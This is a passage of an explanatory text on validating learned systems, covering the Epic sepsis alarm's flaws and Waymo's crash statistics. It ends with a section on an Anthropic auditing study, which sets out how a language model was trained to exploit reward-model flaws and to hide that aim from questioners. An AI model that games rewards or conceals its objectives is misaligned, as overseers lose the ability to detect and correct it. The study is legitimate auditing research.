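Sepsis is much harder to label than the runway corners that people marked in images for the landing system. It is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and doctors recognise it from a combination of signs that can each have other causes. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one in three patients who die in a hospital has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want as much warning as possible.

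In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that predicts sepsis from a patient's record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had tested it properly.

### What the alarm calculates

The first version was a *logistic regression*. It multiplies each item in the record, such as the patient's age, a laboratory result or a drug order, by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

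$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots)}}$$

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic trained its sepsis model on pooled records from three unnamed healthcare organisations. In a hospital, the model recalculates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic suggested raising an alert at a score between 5 and 8.

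Researchers judge such an alarm by several measures:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the program raises an alert.
- *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that turn out to be right.
- *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

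Suppose two patients with sepsis score 8 and 3, and three without it score 5, 2 and 1. There are six ways to pair a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't, and the patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. This calculation doesn't use an alert threshold, so a hospital can't work out from the AUROC how many alerts to expect. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis alarm.

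### The Michigan test

*External validation* means testing a model on patients from outside the places that supplied its training data. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) did this for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019, and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. With an alert threshold of 6, their figures work out as follows:

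| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of those alerts were right. The AUROC was 0.63.

Many of the correct alerts were also of little use because doctors had already given antibiotics promptly. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients who triggered an alert.

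Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. He did not think Epic had made a mistake in its own analysis.

### Sepsis on the bill and sepsis in the body

Singh explained that Epic had taken its labels from billing codes, which hospitals assign to get paid. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the same illness can get a sepsis code at one hospital or department but not another. Epic had also defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

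Clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. If the hospital never bills for a missed case, the patient's label in the training data is "no sepsis". The model then reduces its training loss by giving lower scores to similar patients, who would benefit most from an alarm. Testing on more billing data can't reveal this problem, just as more readings from the faulty sensor couldn't reveal that the value of $w$ was wrong.

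The Michigan researchers identified sepsis using surveillance criteria from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They also accepted diagnostic codes, but only for patients who showed signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. These labels may explain some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. In another hospital study, by Cull and colleagues (2023), the same model reached an AUROC of 0.83 with a definition based on diagnostic codes. But the two studies also had different patients, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the labels.

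Defining sepsis by clinical criteria can also give the model credit for alerts that come after a doctor has already acted. Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics at 10:00 and the patient first meets the criteria at 10:55. An alert at 10:30 counts as a successful prediction because it comes 25 minutes before the patient meets the criteria, even though the doctor ordered treatment half an hour earlier.

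### When treatment gives the answer away

*Label leakage* happens when a model's inputs contain traces of the answer that won't be there when people need the prediction. Antibiotic orders were among the inputs of Epic's first version. Consider a program that uses nothing else and gives a score of 1 to patients with an antibiotic order and 0 to everyone else. In a later Michigan dataset, 76% of the patients with sepsis had such an order. Suppose 20% of the others had one too. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

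$$\frac{0.76 + 0.80}{2} = 0.78$$

This is within the range that Epic reported for its model, although the program uses no information about the patient's body.

Kamran and colleagues tested how much the real model depended on such clues. They took 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and calculated its performance three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions:

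| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test, which helps detect organs short of oxygen. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before these orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

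Besides leakage, thinner records earlier in a stay may explain some of the drop. Patients had a median of 22 orders when treatment began and 79 when they met the criteria. The researchers therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, without doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison model lost 0.09 because predicting earlier is harder, that difficulty accounts for more than half of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost. This division is rough, but it suggests that removing the treatment clues would not have been enough to make Epic's model useful.

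Timing matters just as much for individual alerts. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. The first version of the model raised alerts in 7,183 of them. If sepsis at any time during the visit or hospital stay counts, 31% of the alerts were right. If sepsis had to begin within six hours after the alert, only 7.7% were. The median warning time was zero minutes.

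### One model in many hospitals

Other hospitals also had poor results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the first version, covering 11 sites and 922,754 patients. The combined AUROC was 0.65, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, was entirely below Epic's range. Two of the three studies came from the Michigan hospital and covered overlapping periods, so there were fewer than 11 independent tests.

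In the third study, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The two lowest values came from hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and the two highest from hospitals where 4% to 5% did. One likely reason is that a hospital with many very ill patients has more people who look as if they have sepsis but don't. A hospital that relied on the pooled figure could badly misjudge how well the model works for its own patients.

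### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses *gradient-boosted trees*, a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Its labels follow Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines a suspected infection with worsening organ function. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. They chose each site's alert threshold to give a sensitivity of 60%:

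| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alerts among visits without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version improves on the first, which had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. At most 14% of the first version's alerts were right. The new version depends less on treatment having started. Counting only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test lowered its AUROC by just 0.01 to 0.03. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

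The 60% sensitivity excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis during the first hour without a blood count. The researchers left them out because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The alarm had no usable score for them, so including them would lower its sensitivity there to about 42%.

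The alarm may also have influenced its own labels. Doctors could see the alerts, which may have prompted them to order a culture and antibiotics. The study counted an infection as suspected only if doctors had ordered both, so a false alert could help create the label that made it look correct. However, sepsis rates at the four sites stayed close to their historical levels, which is evidence against a large effect.

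### Why a high AUROC can come with mostly false alarms

MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four systems, yet four out of five of its alerts were false. Take 10,000 patients there. About 180 have sepsis, and at 60% sensitivity the alarm catches 108 of them. Of the 9,820 others, only 4% trigger an alert, but that makes 393 people. The positive predictive value is

$$\frac{108}{108 + 393} \approx 22\%$$

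which matches the reported 20% apart from rounding. The alarm handles each group fairly well, but the group without sepsis is so much larger that even a small error rate produces most of the alerts.

If 20% of the patients had sepsis and the two rates stayed the same, there would be 1,200 correct alerts and 320 false ones, so 79% of the alerts would be correct. Oregon's figures show the same effect on a smaller scale. Oregon had a lower AUROC than MetroHealth and three times its rate of false alerts, but a larger share of Oregon's alerts were correct because sepsis was more common there.

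These figures count each patient once, but the alarm recalculates its score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues calculated that if every score above the threshold counted as an alert, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

A model can appear to perform better or worse depending on whether evaluators count patients or predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to the second version of Epic's model, without local retraining, across 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. Counting patients gave an AUROC of 0.86, with 14.5% of alerts correct. Counting predictions, by checking throughout each stay whether sepsis began in the next eight hours, gave an AUROC of 0.62, with 4% of alerts correct.

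Hospitals can silence repeated alerts, but an early false alert can then suppress a later correct one. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

### One model, three definitions

Even clinical definitions disagree about who has sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing its scores to clinicians. They had retrained it on local records with Sepsis-3 labels. They then scored the same predictions against three definitions, including SEP-1, which underlies US hospital quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event, which public health agencies use to track sepsis:

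| Definition | Cases | AUROC | Positive predictive value at one balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The number of cases varied by a factor of about 2.5 depending on the definition of sepsis, although the model, the patients and the scores stayed the same. Which definition suited the model best depended on the measure. SEP-1 gave the highest AUROC, even though the model had been trained on Sepsis-3, but it gave a much lower positive predictive value than Sepsis-3, partly because it counts fewer patients as cases.

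The mix of patients matters too. About two thirds of the visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home. For patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the Sepsis-3 AUROC was only 0.75. Suppose a model ranks a patient with sepsis above another seriously ill patient 75% of the time, and above someone with a sprained ankle 99% of the time. If two thirds of the patients without sepsis have minor problems, the overall AUROC is

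$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.75 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.99 = 0.91$$

The model is no better at the difficult comparison, but most of the comparisons are now easy.

Dutta and colleagues also looked for leakage and concluded that performance did not fall significantly when they used only predictions made before treatment. This offers limited reassurance for Sepsis-3, because that analysis already stopped at the first culture or antibiotic, so removing predictions after those orders could change little for the patients with sepsis. Removing predictions after the first lactate order did lower the AUROC, from 0.89 to 0.75. The average precision of the alerts also rose, so the comparison may have shifted to a group in which sepsis was more common. The small drop across the four health systems is better evidence that the new version depends less on leaked clues.

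### Models that tie on the test

A model can also fail in a new hospital because its training data did not determine which clues it should use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere.

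A model with two inputs is enough to see how this happens:

$$f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Let $x_1$ measure how ill a patient is and $x_2$ how many tests the doctors have ordered. Suppose the two are always equal in the training hospital, and the right output is twice their value. Then any weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ that add up to 2 give the right output for every patient, both in training and in a test set from the same hospital.

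As in the small model of the goblin habit, gradient descent changes both weights by equal amounts, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. If they start at 0.5 and −0.3, they end at 1.4 and 0.6. If they start at −0.4 and 0.6, they end at 0.5 and 1.5. For a very ill patient in another hospital, with $x_1 = 3$ and no test ordered, the right output is 6, but the two models give 4.2 and 1.5. Unlike the networks with swapped neurons, these two models compute different functions, even though they give the same outputs on the test set.

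D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. They trained 15 versions on data from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using five random seeds for each of three types of network. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. On the ordinary test, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

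Doctors diagnose kidney injury from blood levels of creatinine, a waste product. Most patients have it measured during the morning routine, but those who need closer monitoring may have extra tests at other times. The time of a test is therefore a clue to how worried the staff are. The researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the gaps between the models widened. Two models that differed only in their random seed were affected very differently, and most of the decisions that changed in one did not change in the other.

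Image models gave similar results. Fifty copies of an image classifier, trained with different random seeds, had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated pictures, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina also differed more from one another on images from a camera type missing from their training data.

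Hospitals all ran the first version of the Epic model with the same weights, so its performance varied among them because their patients and practices differed, a case of distribution shift. The model's reliance on treatment probably didn't come from the random seed either. If the labels place the start of sepsis at the moment doctors act, the doctors' orders do help predict the label, and a retrained model would probably use them again. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure *structural*. Fixing it means changing the labels or the inputs.

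When training is underspecified, it may be possible to get a model with the right behaviour without lowering test performance. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, and it did just as well on the ordinary test. They recommend *stress tests*, which change something that shouldn't matter and check whether the predictions change. Averaging many models is a less reliable remedy, because some of them may depend on the wrong clues.

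### Retraining and testing at each hospital

The obvious remedy for a model that performs poorly at a new hospital is to retrain it on local data. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) describes a different sepsis model whose AUROC was 0.84 on US intensive care data and, without retraining, 0.67 on data from eight intensive care units in Berlin. But some of the drop may come from the labels, because the Berlin records lacked microbiological test results and the researchers had to identify infections differently.

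The benefit of retraining Epic's second version is still uncertain. The retrained copies had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, and the copy that Tuttle and colleagues tested without retraining had 0.86. Nobody in these studies compared the two kinds of copy on the same patients, which would be the fairest test. Retraining also can't fix bad labels, and it may teach the model one hospital's routines, such as the hour when nurses draw blood. If the hospital changes that routine, the model may get worse.

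Retraining makes local validation more necessary because each hospital now has its own model, so a good result at Emory no longer tests the parameters used at Michigan. The alert threshold doesn't carry over either, since a score of 14 gave 60% sensitivity at Michigan, but Emory reached the same sensitivity at 37. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold without checking could miss many more patients than expected.

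The most informative local test would run the model without showing staff its alerts, so that the alerts can't affect treatment or labels. The hospital would choose its definition of sepsis beforehand, count only predictions made before treatment, and report how many alerts staff would see for each useful one. It could also shift the recorded times of patients' tests, as D'Amour and colleagues did, to check whether the model depends on the hospital's routine.

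Small hospitals may not have enough sepsis cases to measure the model's sensitivity precisely. By Hoeffding's inequality, which is somewhat cautious here, measuring it to within five percentage points requires about 740 patients with sepsis. The two smallest hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues had 102 between them in five and a half months, so together they would need more than three years to reach 740. They could pool results with similar hospitals that use the same trained copy, but not if each hospital retrained the model separately.

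An accurate alarm may still not help patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests Epic's model improved outcomes. In that study, Cull and colleagues found that the odds of in-hospital death from sepsis were 44% lower after the alerts began. But they identified sepsis from billing codes, and the alerts may have led doctors to diagnose milder cases. Suppose a hospital has 100 sepsis patients, of whom 20 die. If the alerts lead doctors to diagnose 50 more patients with mild sepsis, of whom one dies, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though the alarm hasn't saved anyone.

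## Waymo's driverless cars: how much operation counts as evidence

There is very little evidence on whether Epic's sepsis alarm saves lives, but far more on how much harm Waymo's driverless taxis do. US regulators require Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, to report its crashes, even minor ones. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

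Waymo uses neural networks to recognise what is around the car, predict how other road users will move and help choose a path. The networks work with detailed maps, conventional code and remote staff whom the car can contact for information in confusing situations. The crash record measures the whole system, so it can't establish that any one network is correct.

### What Waymo checks before a release

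*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each new version of its driving system. The evidence comes from simulation, closed test tracks and public roads. The criteria are meant to suit any design, so they don't treat the learned parts separately.

In one set of tests, another road user does something dangerous, and Waymo compares its system's response with that of a model of a driver who is sober and watching the road. Another criterion is a predicted collision rate, which Waymo calculates from real collisions and near misses and from simulations of how they might otherwise have turned out. Other criteria cover traffic rules, pedestrians and cyclists, cybersecurity, and cars that stop where they shouldn't. Some concern the process, such as whether engineers have finished analysing the known hazards.

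A board of senior staff makes the final decision. It can also limit where a version drives and how many miles it covers at first. Separately, Waymo maintains a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that this approval process keeps the risk acceptable. Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, so outsiders can't judge how hard the tests are to pass.

Simulation can also cover crashes that are too rare to wait for. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but a sample of human crashes can't include crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

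### How many miles without a death

In 2013, US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no worse. With no deaths at all, the zero-failure rule gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

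More demanding questions need far more driving:

| What the miles should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million |

Waymo's total is now close to the required 275 million miles, but that requirement applies only if nobody dies in a crash involving the cars. A single death raises it to about 435 million. Waymo doesn't yet compare deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too small. Thomas (2016) pointed out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that such a calculation also assumes both kinds of driver face the same conditions equally often.

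No practical amount of testing could show that the most critical aircraft software is reliable enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight may be at most one in a billion. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

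At 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving is about one per 3.7 million hours. The aircraft requirement is about 2,700 times stricter, which is why a taxi company can hope to measure its death rate but an aircraft maker can't.

Even if a program improves steadily as developers repair its faults, reaching the required reliability can take impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

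They did find an exception for programs that rarely receive an input and can run much faster in tests than in use. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, 16 days of testing would be enough. The exception doesn't apply to flight-control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second. Car developers can run many simulations at once, but simulated miles support a claim about deaths only if dangerous situations in the simulator are realistic and as common as they are on the road.

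### The comparison with human drivers

Injuries are common enough to compare now. Over the 271.3 million miles, Waymo found 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. This is a reduction of 82%, or 841 crashes. The figures count every such crash in which a Waymo car was hit or hit something while driving itself, whoever was at fault. The reduction differs by type of crash:

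| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
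| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear. In many of them, another driver may have run into the back of the Waymo car. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports only one rear-end collision in which Waymo's car was behind, and that collision was simulated. However, those data come from a much older system with human operators on board. A car can also contribute to being hit from behind by braking unexpectedly.

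Some kinds of crash are still too rare for a firm conclusion. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag inflated, where human drivers would have had 13. With a count of nine, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average runs from about 4 to 17, so the true difference could be anything from 68% fewer crashes to 31% more. For intersections, the counts were 12 and 241, and the interval runs from 91% to 97% fewer. Waymo had only three crashes with a serious injury or death, against 58 expected, but the gap is so large that even the cautious end of the interval is a reduction of about 85%. (These intervals treat the human figures as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.)

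Waymo can easily count its own crashes, but estimating a comparable crash rate for human drivers takes more work. Waymo starts with police records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. It then adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose people do 80% of a city's driving in the suburbs, where they have one crash per million miles, and 20% in the centre, where they have six. Their average across the city is two crashes per million miles. If Waymo does half its driving in the centre, its crash rate should instead be compared with a human rate of 3.5.

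Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, both for human drivers and for its driverless cars. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, which is one crash in 200 miles. A driverless car that travels 100 miles and hits somebody else's car has one crash in 100 miles, so it looks twice as dangerous although it did no worse than either person. Counting crashed vehicles gives the same rate for both, one per 100 miles.

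Finally, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police, and raises the human injury rate accordingly.

### Is the benchmark fair?

These choices matter because the 82% depends heavily on getting the local human rate right. Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles is only 13% lower than Kalra and Paddock's national figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or 0.77 per million. The national figure is the wrong comparison, because it includes freeways and country roads, leaves out unreported injuries and counts injured people instead of crashed vehicles.

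Without the correction for unreported injuries, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74%. Waymo also compares crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, with no such correction, and again finds a reduction of 82%. This comparison also helps answer the objection that Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty and so have nobody inside to injure, because their airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

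Matching the roads that people and Waymo's cars drive on is harder. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The location adjustment partly addresses this by comparing people and cars in the same areas, but it can't account for the time of day, because human mileage is recorded as yearly averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison understates Waymo's relative safety if its cars do a larger share of their driving then than people do, and overstates it if they do a smaller share.

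Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. That is reasonable, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a different comparison. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles addresses the point about old cars. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent car models and 92% fewer than all cars.

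Independent studies mostly agree that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, but in Austin the rate was higher than for human drivers. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin over a later and longer period. Both results can be correct because they cover different kinds of crashes.

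*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers' rate, while the rate for Cruise, then a rival company, was much higher. This kind of comparison can therefore show that a driverless car does worse than human drivers.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids estimating mileage by comparing only the mix of crash types. In Waymo's figures, intersection crashes make up about 39% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and 8% of Waymo's. An error in the total human mileage wouldn't change either share. The method can't show whether Waymo has fewer crashes overall, but its results are consistent with the large reductions at intersections.

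Altogether, this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on surface streets in these cities. I am more confident that there was a reduction than I am about its size.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

In November 2025 Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes the company's engineers, who say that collisions at freeway speed are more severe and that roadworks and police operations can look different there. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the 82% figure provides almost no evidence about this new operating condition.

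Waymo stopped its freeway service in May 2026 and recalled 3,871 cars in June, after at least 13 had driven into closed construction zones, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Such a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, usually fixed with new software. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that freeway service resumed in July.

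On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo restricted where its cars could drive, but on 9 November three more entered closed lanes. That made 11 such cases since the start of October, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

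California barred the driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended its freeway service everywhere. The state's motor vehicle department noted that the company had already taken corrective action after the cases in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

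On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned the closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision on 8 May. A Waymo car had correctly recognised a stop signal from a police officer directing traffic, and stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and when the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November.

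None of the closed-lane cases caused a collision, so none would count in a crash rate. Even if one in twenty had injured somebody, the 24 cases reported in the two recalls would have added about one injury crash to Waymo's roughly 180, and the reduction would still round to 82%. The average doesn't measure the risk to a road worker behind the cones. Finding such a fault requires testing that particular situation, or investigating each strange event even when nobody gets hurt.

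### When an update changes the parameters

The 271.3 million miles were driven with more than one set of parameters. A new release may contain retrained networks, in which case the earlier miles tested a different learned function. Waymo pools data from its releases because splitting it would make each comparison less precise, and researchers who study other car safety systems do the same. The pooled data is a sensible way to measure how many crashes the service has prevented so far, but a weaker basis for trusting the next version Waymo installs.

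Suppose a new release is no better than a human driver and drove the latest 10 million of those miles, while earlier versions drove the rest at 0.67 injury crashes per million. The overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 79%.

The actual record shows no sign of such a decline. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* notes that an earlier comparison found an 80% reduction over the first 7.1 million miles. More than 97% of the current total miles were driven later, with newer software, and the reduction is about the same, although the cities and the method have changed somewhat. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling.

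Waymo's cars don't drive enough miles to check the death rate of each software version separately. The fleet covered roughly 50 million miles between April and June 2026. If one version had driven all of them without a death, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the rate for human drivers.

Developers can recover some of the lost evidence with *regression tests*, which check that a new version still does what the old one did well. Waymo compares each release's predicted collisions with those of earlier releases, and reuses data from old versions when it judges that the data still apply to the new one's behaviour. Suppose engineers record one situation per mile driven and test the new version on 300,000 of them, picked at random. If it acts at least as safely as the old version in all of them, the engineers can be 95% confident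 that it does worse in at most one situation in 100,000. Human drivers have about one death per 92 million miles, so the update could add deaths at that rate only if at least one in about 900 of its worse decisions killed somebody.

This is much stronger evidence than the same 300,000 miles of fresh driving would give, because it builds on what the old version had already shown. But it depends on an accurate simulator, since other drivers may react differently once the car does something new. It also covers only situations like the recorded ones, which may not include closed freeway lanes.

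The value of new miles as evidence also depends on what engineers already had reason to believe. Suppose a new version has either the human death rate or a tenth of it. If engineers start 50% confident in the lower rate, 50 million miles without a death raise their confidence to 62%. If good tests have already made them 95% confident, it rises to 97%. Either way, most of the confidence comes from the earlier evidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by one of the researchers who published a reply to Kalra and Paddock, makes the same point and adds that strong claims remain hard to prove.

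That earlier confidence needs evidence, even when an update is meant to fix a known fault. In November 2025 Waymo updated its software because its cars had been illegally passing stopped school buses. The Austin school district counted at least five more violations afterwards, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A year later, federal investigators opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Waymo also resumed its freeway service in July 2026 after changes that didn't solve the problem.

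Waymo's gradual rollouts limit the damage when an update is worse than expected. If a release drives only a million miles at first and crashes as often as human drivers do, it would cause about four injury crashes, compared with fewer than one at Waymo's usual rate. A million miles is too few to confirm that a release is good, but four injury crashes would be reason enough to stop and investigate before the whole fleet received it.

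## A language model trained with a hidden aim: what auditors can find

A language model that secretly pursues the wrong aim may leave no evidence as obvious as the crashes that let Waymo stop a bad release early. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find such an aim. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to keep quiet about it. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

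### Planting the aim

The flaws concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. For example, these models supposedly gave higher scores to answers that added chocolate to recipes, recommended films, used unnecessary decimal places or put a country's population in brackets.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, describe the training and repeat it with Llama 3.3, a model whose parameters are public. It has three stages:

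1. *Reading.* The model trains on artificial documents that describe 52 flaws in reward models. It learns what reward models supposedly like, but nobody has rewarded it for acting on this.
2. *Exploiting.* Marks and colleagues fine-tuned their model on example answers and then used reinforcement learning. The replication used a simpler method, *direct preference optimisation*. For each prompt, the researchers sampled several answers, counted how many flaws each one exploited, and trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest.
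3. *Concealing.* Another AI model questions the model in many ways to make it confess. Further training then makes evasive answers more likely and confessions less likely.

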